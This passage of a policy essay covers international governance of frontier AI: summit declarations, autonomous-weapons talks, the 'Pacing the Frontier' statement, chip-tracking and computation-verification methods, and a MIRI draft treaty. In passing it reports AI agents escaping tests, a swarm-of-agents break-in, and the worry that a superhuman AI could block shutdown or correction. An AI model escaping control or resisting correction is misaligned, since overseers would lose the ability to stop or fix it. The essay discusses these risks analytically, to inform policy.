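The AI summits have run long enough to test the view that confidence-building should come first. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating when a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the main statement, although China signed it. In New Delhi a year later, dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that gave more attention to access to AI and its economic benefits.

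The summit series continued and brought in more countries, but unlike the European measures between 1975 and 1986, it did not become more demanding. Governments at New Delhi accepted no inspections and no common limit on frontier models. The name also changed, from the "AI Safety Summit" in 2023 to the "AI Impact Summit" in 2026. The four declarations show little steady progress towards a treaty.

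Some of the promises did become binding elsewhere. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and to publish safety frameworks much like those the companies had promised in Seoul. The Council of Europe convention takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD's voluntary principles. The voluntary agreements saved lawmakers time by giving them wording and working examples. So far, the results have been domestic laws and a convention that largely does not regulate frontier development.

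The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, have moved more slowly. In November 2013 members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to discuss the subject, and their experts first met in 2014. In 2019 governments endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 António Guterres called for a binding ban by 2026 on weapons that operate without human control.

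Governments missed that date, but on 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to begin developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

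Thirteen years of talks have therefore led to a decision to start drafting. Defenders of the process can say that the principles survived and give the drafters something to build on. Meanwhile, military technology kept developing. A 2021 UN report described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as an autonomous weapon used in combat, and Shoker and colleagues cite the dispute that followed over whether it had acted autonomously. A requirement to record and share how such systems behave might have settled the dispute, but the principles did not include one.

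Much of the delay came from negotiating in a forum that required consensus. More than 120 countries had said they wanted a binding agreement, but they kept negotiating where a few military powers could block one. The talks are poor evidence that confidence-building itself is slow, because two willing governments could set up a hotline in months.

### Slow foundations or a substitute for limits

Analysts interviewed for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) thought modest steps could lead to deeper cooperation between the United States and China, though not soon. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes bold joint action very difficult. On this view, the September agreement is a foundation that can't be expected to restrain development yet.

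Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious sequence to the Security Council that month. It would begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check each other's promises and, after that, a global system for warning of dangers. One draft agreement on superintelligence also proceeds in stages. The United States and China have begun with part of Amodei's final stage, probably because neither side has to promise anything about its own models to set up a warning channel.

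Critics fear that a confidence-building step such as a dialogue with China relieves the pressure for real limits. Executives from leading AI companies had just asked the Security Council for shared rules, and two of them had slowed their own development. A president facing such demands can cite the dialogue as a response while rejecting international control. The American proposal on autonomous weapons is the clearest example of this danger, since it offered a long nonbinding process to countries that wanted a treaty.

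This charge is harder to prove for the September agreement. A hotline can replace a treaty only if a treaty was available, and nothing in Trump's public statements suggests that he would have accepted limits if his officials had refused to set up the hotline. The charge is stronger against Burnham, who could introduce a binding law at home, and against the military powers in Geneva.

If confidence-building measures are leading to a treaty rather than replacing one, they should become stricter over time, as they did in Europe. Between the Helsinki and Stockholm agreements, governments lowered the size of military exercise they had to announce, doubled the notice period and gave up their right to refuse inspectors. Washington and Beijing could similarly define a reportable incident, set a deadline for reporting it and test the channel with a false alarm before a real incident occurs. After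 a few years, they would have a record of what each side had disclosed and how quickly, which would help treaty negotiators judge how far to rely on the other side's reports. If AI agents escape from another test and neither government uses the channel, it will be much harder to describe the September agreement as a first step towards a treaty.

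## The view that verification tools should come first

Some people who expect the world to need limits on frontier AI think governments could not yet tell whether a rival was complying. They want governments to build the means of checking now and decide later whether to use them. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies backed this idea in the summer of 2026. Inspectors could already visit a known data centre, but nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival what the chips inside were computing without exposing secrets. Finding hidden chips is likely to become harder as training becomes more efficient.

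### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing or pausing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the central passages. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They also wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

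The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the statement's wording careful and slightly vague. People who wanted a slowdown within months could sign it alongside people who hoped never to need one.

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a count by the user akrolsmir (2026), who copied the list that day. By 2 August it had 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind's head of safety Anca Dragan, and Ilya Sutskever, who had co-written OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an inspection agency.

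Some of the employers supported this as well as their staff. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman says that OpenAI helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The companies' support makes the proposal more practical, since the tools have to work in their data centres. It also requires little of them, because a company can endorse research on verification without giving up any training runs.

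### Amodei's three steps

Amodei made a stronger case that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face break-in also worried him, even though it did little damage. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

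Amodei's plan has three levels. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order, so his plan does not require every tool to exist before diplomatic talks begin.

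*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November 2026, outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. It still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and it supported keeping US controls on chip exports while the United States pursued coordination with China.

### What the Institute for Progress would build

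The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, turned the employees' request into 23 recommendations later in 2026. It does not think the evidence justifies a slowdown yet. It proposes that experts set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous. If companies crossed one of those thresholds, governments would encourage them to move staff and chips to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing models.

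Such a rule is much harder to check than a complete stop. IFP thinks that for a reliable agreement today, governments would probably have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Without better tools, it warns, "pacing" could become "a euphemism for pausing it". The case for building tools first is therefore strongest for agreements that would let most AI work continue.

IFP wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would give researchers access to advanced hardware, whose price is a serious obstacle because one rack of servers can cost more than $3 million. It would also run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that an opponent cheated. It would also coordinate a pilot data centre in which outsiders could verify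 the work.

Two of IFP's recommendations concern diplomacy. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. IFP wants Washington to use it to develop shared guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability, and to discuss which verification methods the two countries would use and whether they would inspect each other or rely on a third party. IFP also wants the ten members of the international network of AI institutes to work on verification methods with countries outside the network, including China. Other countries matter partly because American and Chinese companies both use large numbers of chips abroad.

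IFP acknowledges that American leadership of the research might make other governments trust the results less, but it considers speed more important than international support. That may be a mistake, because the main purpose of the tools is to convince Beijing. Chinese engineers who helped design a monitoring device would have more reason to believe it did not contain an American back door. IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead, which could give China another reason to suspect the project.

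### Counting and locating the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide checking a compute limit into three jobs: stopping violations in monitored data centres, keeping newly made chips from going anywhere else, and finding chips that are already hidden. They reviewed eight proposed agreements and found that the drafters had paid most attention to the first.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies are involved in making them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the specialised memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it to a monitored building. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work with today's technology, though they set aside the legal, commercial and political obstacles.

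Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it had located the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the total, in a search limited to large sites. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might reveal them.

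Governments could practise verification when they enforce export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reviews ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. An auditor might direct a live video tour of a data centre, which is a relatively established method, or ask a buyer at short notice to send back a particular chip, which is a new one. Both are fairly invasive. These checks would give officials useful experience, but a buyer who accepts them to obtain American chips is in a weaker position than a government negotiating a treaty as an equal.

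### Inspecting data centres

Site visits need no scientific breakthrough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as "currently deployable" but says they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The review also cites earlier work in which Miles Brundage and others judged that the most demanding audits, which include short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips, were not yet feasible.

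A visitor to a data centre can count the racks of chips and see whether they are switched on. That is enough to check a shutdown, because the operator can cut power to the whole building from one point. But a visit is not enough to check a rule that permits only some work, because a rack training a prohibited model looks the same as one answering customers' questions.

### Confirming a computation without seeing the model

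The most ambitious methods would let a government prove what its chips had computed while keeping the model secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to describe how this might work for projects that use thousands of chips over several months.

One approach is to rerun a small part of the training. The developer declares its code and data and stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each stage, which prevents it from substituting different files later. Devices on the network cables record the data passing between chips. An inspector then picks a few stages at random and has them repeated on a small cluster of computers that both sides trust. The inspector learns whether the results match but never sees the model.

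Even a low rate of checking can catch extensive cheating. If inspectors check a share s of the stages at random and the developer has falsified k of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − s)^k. Checking 1 per cent gives a 95 per cent chance of catching a developer who falsified 300 stages, but a less than 10 per cent chance if the developer falsified ten. The formula assumes that rerunning a falsified stage always exposes it. But the same program can give slightly different results on two runs, so a developer might be able to pass off some falsified results as normal variation.

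Power meters are a cruder check. Training draws a lot of electricity in coordinated bursts, while answering users' requests usually draws less, and more steadily. IFP considers it an open question whether meters would still work if an operator disguised one as the other. Chips could also keep a secure log of their activity. Baker and colleagues think this might eventually have the smallest margin of error, but governments would have to trust the suppliers and might need to replace insecure chips.

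By 2026 engineers had begun to build parts of such systems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that passes between a cluster and the outside world, even if the two sides have no processor they both trust. Inspectors would still have to analyse the record to judge compliance. The engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot for rerunning computations on one rack of Nvidia chips, which is tiny compared with a frontier data centre. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including the failures. Both firms would benefit from more spending on verification.

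### Evaluators inside companies, and spies

Embedded evaluators are already at work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees', as it described in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Amodei compares such evaluators to the officials whom bank regulators place inside banks. METR cannot impose penalties, however, and Dave Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious ones.

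Evaluators of this kind see far more of a company's secrets than any other inspector would. That makes them useful for national regulation and for agreements among allies, but the US government seems very unlikely to give a Chinese official the same access to Anthropic. Evaluators could still help verify a treaty if each country used its own and if other methods confirmed their reports.

National intelligence agencies can monitor compliance without anyone's permission, using satellites, intercepted messages, informants and records of chip sales. IFP expects them to play a large part if governments strike a deal before better tools are ready, as they have long done for nuclear treaties. Baker and colleagues list intelligence, interviews and whistleblower protection among the methods with a precedent. But outsiders find intelligence hard to confirm, and an agency that accuses a rival of cheating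 may have to choose between publishing its evidence and protecting its source.

| Method | Readiness in 2026 | What a rival could learn | Remaining wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking new chips | Feasible with existing supply chains | How many chips a country has, and where | Little technical delay |
| Finding existing chips | Reliable for large sites only | Little beyond location and size | No date, and harder as sites shrink |
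| Inspecting known data centres | Ready for basic visits | Layout, hardware and scale of operations | None for basic visits; no date for the strictest audits |
| Confirming computations | Pilots on single racks | In principle only whether the claim is true; much more if the device is insecure | Substantial research, with no agreed date |
| Embedded evaluators | In use at some American companies | Methods, plans and unreleased models | None at home; unlikely between rivals |
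| National intelligence | In use | Nothing that the inspected side chooses to share | None, but coverage is uncertain |

The lack of dates for verification tools is a problem for anyone who wants the tools to come first. IFP calls the field immature and estimates that barely 50 people work on it worldwide. Its consortium would decide when each tool needs to be ready, but IFP does not predict when any of them will be. Companies have given more specific dates for the technology that governments might want to control. OpenAI, for example, hopes to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

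### Three possible regimes

Governments also have to decide what they want to verify. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares three arrangements for militarily important AI. Under non-proliferation, the countries that already have the technology would keep it from spreading and agree on norms for its use. A verification regime would limit what every country develops and send inspectors to check. An international monopoly would put the most advanced AI under a single organisation.

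They concluded that it was too soon to tell which approach was most feasible. Only non-proliferation had a strong precedent among powerful military technologies, but AI might spread too easily for this approach to work as well as it has for nuclear weapons. Verification would deal with more of the risks, though some of its difficulties might have no technical solution. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, but it might weaken national sovereignty.

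Their doubts about verification go beyond the equipment. A missile remains useful after an inspector has counted it, but a cyber weapon can lose its value once an opponent knows how it works. They also found no clear example of major powers limiting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and wrote that great powers had not accepted inspections as invasive as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. That last point needs some qualification, because under a 1987 missile treaty American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, checking what came out. The inspectors did not examine how the factory built its missiles, and modern proposals to monitor the cables leaving a data centre rely on a similar compromise.

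Emery-Xu and colleagues still thought that several policies would bring high returns under all three arrangements. Their analysis of the AI supply chain suggests that, because so few companies make advanced chips, governments could keep a register of the chips, which would help stop proliferation, verify a limit or supply a monopoly. They also argued for setting up rules before the technology spreads, perhaps by letting people use advanced models only through a controlled connection. Devices that confirm particular computations are riskier to invest in, because their design depends on which rules governments eventually choose.

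### Whether political will is the missing part

Supporters of an immediate agreement argue that governments already have enough tools to begin and lack only the will. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so US controls alone would not be enough.

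IFP's own analysis supports part of this objection. Governments could verify a crude agreement now if they were willing to accept intrusive inspections and closed data centres, but they cannot verify a precise one that stops only dangerous research. When officials say a treaty is impossible to verify, they may mean that they don't want to accept what a verifiable treaty would require.

Better verification tools could make a treaty easier to support. Koopmanschap and Barten expect more political support for an agreement if monitoring lets permitted work continue. Political will and tools therefore depend on each other, and some will already exists. US congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the employees' statement within a week, in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026). *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), by the LessWrong user josefely, cites an autumn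 AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Neither the endorsement nor the poll commits anyone to a treaty, and President Trump has rejected international control of AI.

Spending on the tools would be a better sign of a government's will. IFP suggests at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing body, and estimates that an ideal cluster for developing verification devices would cost tens of millions of dollars. The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions a year on data centres. A government that wants to keep its options open but will not pay these sums probably lacks the will as well as the tools.

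### Tools that are never good enough

The other objection is that a government reluctant to sign a treaty can always ask for better tools. The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 give some support for this. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all tests, but could not agree on inspections to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. The United States asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. They instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, because each country could detect those from outside the other's territory.

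Supporters of verification research often cite Project Vela, the American programme that studied how to detect nuclear tests. Its first satellites went into orbit a week after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect, so the American and Soviet governments had not waited for the whole system. But the treaty allowed underground testing, which continued for decades. A 1974 treaty to limit the size of underground explosions did not enter into force until 1990, after American and Soviet scientists had measured explosions at each other's test sites. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, with plans for a worldwide network of sensors. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, when some senators still said it was impossible to verify, and it has not entered into force.

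Doubts about verification do not always prevent an agreement. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 without any inspections. But such doubts can delay a treaty long after the equipment has improved. "Pacing the Frontier" risks such a delay because it asks for tools without stating how good they must be or when negotiations should start.

Others have proposed ways to avoid the delay. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on companies to immediately set up a joint framework for pacing. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a UN process on verification "before the next major leap in capability". If negotiations took place while the verification tools were being built, engineers would also learn which claims they need to prove. Amodo says it still needs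 companies and governments to decide this.

Waiting has another drawback that did not arise with nuclear tests. Seismologists kept getting better at detecting explosions, whereas hidden AI training may become harder to detect. Devices for confirming computations should improve with research, but better algorithms will let a smaller and less visible data centre reach the same capability. Factories also keep producing chips that no international inspector has registered. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail.

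### How much detection is enough

No inspection system catches everything, so negotiators need a standard for how much detection is enough. In the 1980s, the American arms control negotiator Paul Nitze suggested that a country should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies a similar idea to nuclear material. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

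An AI agreement would need its own quantity and deadline. Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, and each hidden chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for an H100. The table shows how long a secret project would take if training efficiency improved sixfold a year, the central estimate from Ho and colleagues.

| Hidden chips | Starting today | Starting in one year | In two years | In three years |
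| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000, near the limit of satellite detection | 9½ months | 7 weeks | 8 days | About a day |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 16 months | 11 weeks | 13 days |

These figures are only illustrative, because a secret project would also need experiments, skilled staff and knowledge of the better methods. But they show how quickly a tolerable gap could become dangerous. Today inspectors might have most of a year to find a site with 10,000 chips, but two years later a yearly inspection would almost certainly come too late. Even if governments accounted for 99 per cent of the world's frontier chips, about 200,000 would be unaccounted for, enough for twenty such sites.

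The required chance of detection also depends on what a violator stands to gain. If an undetected violation brings a gain G and a detected one brings a loss L, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds G / (G + L). When the gain and loss are equal, that threshold is 50 per cent. When the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors need to catch more than 90 per cent of violations. Governments can lower the threshold by agreeing on heavy penalties in advance, which is as useful as better sensors and needs no new technology.

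A duty to report incidents such as an escaped AI agent could rely at first on whistleblowers and existing intelligence, because a government would gain little by hiding one from its partners. But governments would want a nearly complete count of the world's chips before they stopped work on superintelligence, because a rival that expected it to bring a permanent advantage would see an enormous gain in cheating. Registering new chips now would make that count possible later, whether or not governments had decided to sign an agreement.

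## The view that a binding agreement should be negotiated now

Supporters of an immediate agreement think superintelligence could be a mistake that nobody gets the chance to correct, so waiting for clear evidence before setting rules would mean acting too late. They agree with critics that scientists understand AI poorly, that Washington and Beijing distrust each other, and that inspectors lack good tools. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty that would ban large training runs worldwide. Two narrower designs would stop development only when testers find an unacceptable risk or when agreed warning signs appear.

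### Why later could be too late

Safety rules usually improve after accidents. In Frazier's car-safety example, engineers could study each crash and make the next car safer. But an AI system far more capable than people might prevent anyone from switching it off or correcting its goals. Critics would then get the evidence they want to wait for only when the disaster happened.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made this argument in TIME in March 2023. An open letter had just asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and he refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He warned that the critical thresholds might not be obvious and that a laboratory could cross one without noticing.

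In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and two other MIRI researchers argue that governments have to stop well short of the danger because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments must control how people use it as well as limit training, which takes much more intrusive monitoring. Meanwhile, factories keep making chips that inspectors would later have to find, and states that come to see AI as decisive may build secret data centres.

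The researchers start from a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI causes human extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, and point out that regulators in other fields act on risks hundreds of times less likely. They also cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. These figures are guesses about something that has never happened, so they are only loosely comparable to engineers' risk estimates for nuclear plants.

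The argument also assumes that useful warnings will be scarce. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, people would be poorly prepared by several years of limited warnings like the break-ins of 2026, in which models misbehaved, people noticed and the damage was small. Experiments on weaker models can provide evidence about whether they are right but cannot settle it.

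Some who share the worry want a long delay, but not necessarily a ban. In July 2026 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay would give society more time to prepare and solve the problems involved. Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, called waiting for a catastrophe before governing AI "surrender."

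### The MIRI draft

The draft treaty, which has fifteen articles, defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how close a given model is to superintelligence, the parties would give up the steps toward it as well as building it. The halt could last for decades. Leaders might lift it once researchers had a record of several years of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals its designers intend) and experts agreed that the methods worked.

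Any country could join, but the United States and China would run the agreement. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus and can amend the treaty for everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but other countries were free to continue, one of them might catch up within a couple of years.

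A technical body under the Council would review training runs and track chips. In urgent cases its director-general could change a compute threshold immediately, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. That is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds go out of date, because no parliament would have to ratify the new threshold.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
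| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer reports its code and data in advance and uses only approved techniques; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both consent |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The ceiling of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and developers had passed it before the draft appeared. Between 50 and 100 models exceeded it by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low to leave a margin for more efficient methods. Owners could keep running existing models, so people would keep their chatbots, but developers could not train new general-purpose models above the ceiling.

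These limits would be enforced mainly by controlling chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and countries outside the agreement would normally get none.

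The table uses the researchers' assumption that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, a fast but achievable rate. The last column gives the date by which they expect authorities to have registered clusters of each size.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 | Expected registration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
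| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Year 2 |

Registering the largest clusters first makes sense, because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. But authorities that needed until the second year to register the smallest clusters would miss the treaty's 120-day deadline. Taken literally, the draft would put most of its members in breach within months.

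#### Limits on research

Because better methods would make a cap on computation less effective, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited part of this work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, would remain unrestricted.

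Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is workable here because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials would interview former AI researchers, track where they worked next, and place auditors in some organisations. But the boundary between restricted and permitted research would be hard to police, because a chemist's better method for training a model on molecules may also be a better way to train any model.

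#### Inspections, force and withdrawal

Inspectors would at first work on site at declared data centres, since remote methods are not ready. If a party suspected a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to grant access. Each country would have to accept up to twenty of these inspections a year. The draft also protects whistleblowers and obliges countries to offer them and their families asylum.

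However, both a challenge inspection and a finding that a country has broken the treaty need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. This procedure is weaker than the one Scher and colleagues modelled it on, from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. Between the two countries that matter most, the agreement would depend on each one's own intelligence services, which, under the draft, would work in parallel with the official inspectors.

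Enforcement begins with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, any party with credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacking country must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not seize territory or overthrow a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

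A party could leave on twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues admit that such terms may not hold, since sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, though it is hard to imagine either military accepting that.

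### Six stages, beginning with confidence-building

The four researchers say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They therefore sketch six stages that could lead to it, which they call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration, promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against essential services, and begin tracking chips. In the second, they would open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year, and give notice of large training runs. They would wait until the third stage to negotiate limits and test ways of checking chips. The full agreement would take effect in the fourth. The fifth would give researchers time to solve the safety problems, and the sixth would be the careful development of superintelligence.

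The researchers agree with much of the case for building confidence first. Their opening steps are much the same, and the communication channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 would fit easily into the second stage. They also accept that arms control has usually developed this way, but they do not accept that the later stages should depend on proof of danger. Their early measures prepare for a limit that the parties already have in mind, whereas a hotline alone does not commit anyone to further steps.

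The stages have no dates, which is a serious gap in an argument based on urgency. Suppose the first three took even five years, a third of the time Europe needed to get from Helsinki to limits on tanks. By then, more efficient methods would make a ceiling of 10^24 much less protective, and inspectors would have many more chips to find. Scher and colleagues' plan needs early stages that last long enough to build confidence but finish before the limits stop working.

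Part of the design may already be out of date. The design allows existing models to keep running because, in August 2025, the researchers did not think those models could substantially speed up work on superintelligence. If Amodei is right that AI now helps to build its successors, by the researchers' reasoning governments would also need to monitor what models are used for, which is harder than stopping new training.

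### Manheim on the demand for exact text

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, answers a different objection, that nobody can yet say what an AI treaty would contain. He thinks this objection reverses the normal order of diplomacy, in which governments first agree on a goal and negotiators then work out the rules, often with a procedure for updating them. Nobody needs to know in advance which chips inspectors will track or where a threshold will fall, because the purpose of the talks is to find answers the parties can accept.

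Manheim contrasts the pandemic agreement with nuclear treaties. Governments began work on the pandemic agreement in 2021 without a common idea of what it should achieve, and ended with a broad text that demands little. Nuclear powers wanted to avoid nuclear war but did not know how, and over several decades they signed a series of treaties on different parts of the problem. Manheim's goal for AI is that nobody builds superintelligence until people are sure it is safe. He doesn't expect complete drafts such as MIRI's to determine the final text, because governments rarely accept a solution that someone else wrote before the talks began.

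This is a convincing reply to anyone who objects only to missing detail. MIRI's researchers describe their numbers as guesses and leave many definitions to annexes. The reply also supports the case for holding talks alongside research on verification.

The reply is much weaker against people who doubt that the goal is shared. Manheim relies on experts' agreement that the risk is real, but governments would have to sign the treaty. People can also agree on "no unsafe superintelligence" and still disagree about who decides what is safe. In one of Manheim's own examples, the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed in 1946 to rid the world of nuclear weapons but could not agree on how to do it. Which side would give up its advantage first was a detail of the plan, but also the main conflict of interest.

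Some evidence suggests that governments share an interest in avoiding the worst outcomes. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026) describes a study by the think tank Strategic Foresight Group that found governments, including those of the United States, China, India and Brazil, were adopting complementary approaches to the most severe risks. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, the common elements are a list of extreme risks, a compute threshold, testing before release and incident reporting. Sundeep Waslekar, the study's main author, wants thresholds to cover only those extreme risks and not to become centralised global regulation. This agreement gives governments a basis for talks, though not yet for a worldwide halt.

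Even if the United States and China both feared disaster, they would still compete for position. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will reject any deal that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. The MIRI draft has this problem because it would let each country keep its existing models but stop both from training better ones, which would preserve much of the lead the United States held when it took effect. McBride and Thierer fear the opposite, that the United States would lose its lead under a treaty.

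Trade threats could also confirm Chinese suspicions. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks might become another attempt to contain the country's rise. She wants to keep the talks separate from the rest of the economic contest, with no package deal. Her approach is nearly the opposite of Salib's threat, but both start from the fact that Beijing does not yet see a limit as in its interest.

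### A treaty that halts only dangerous models

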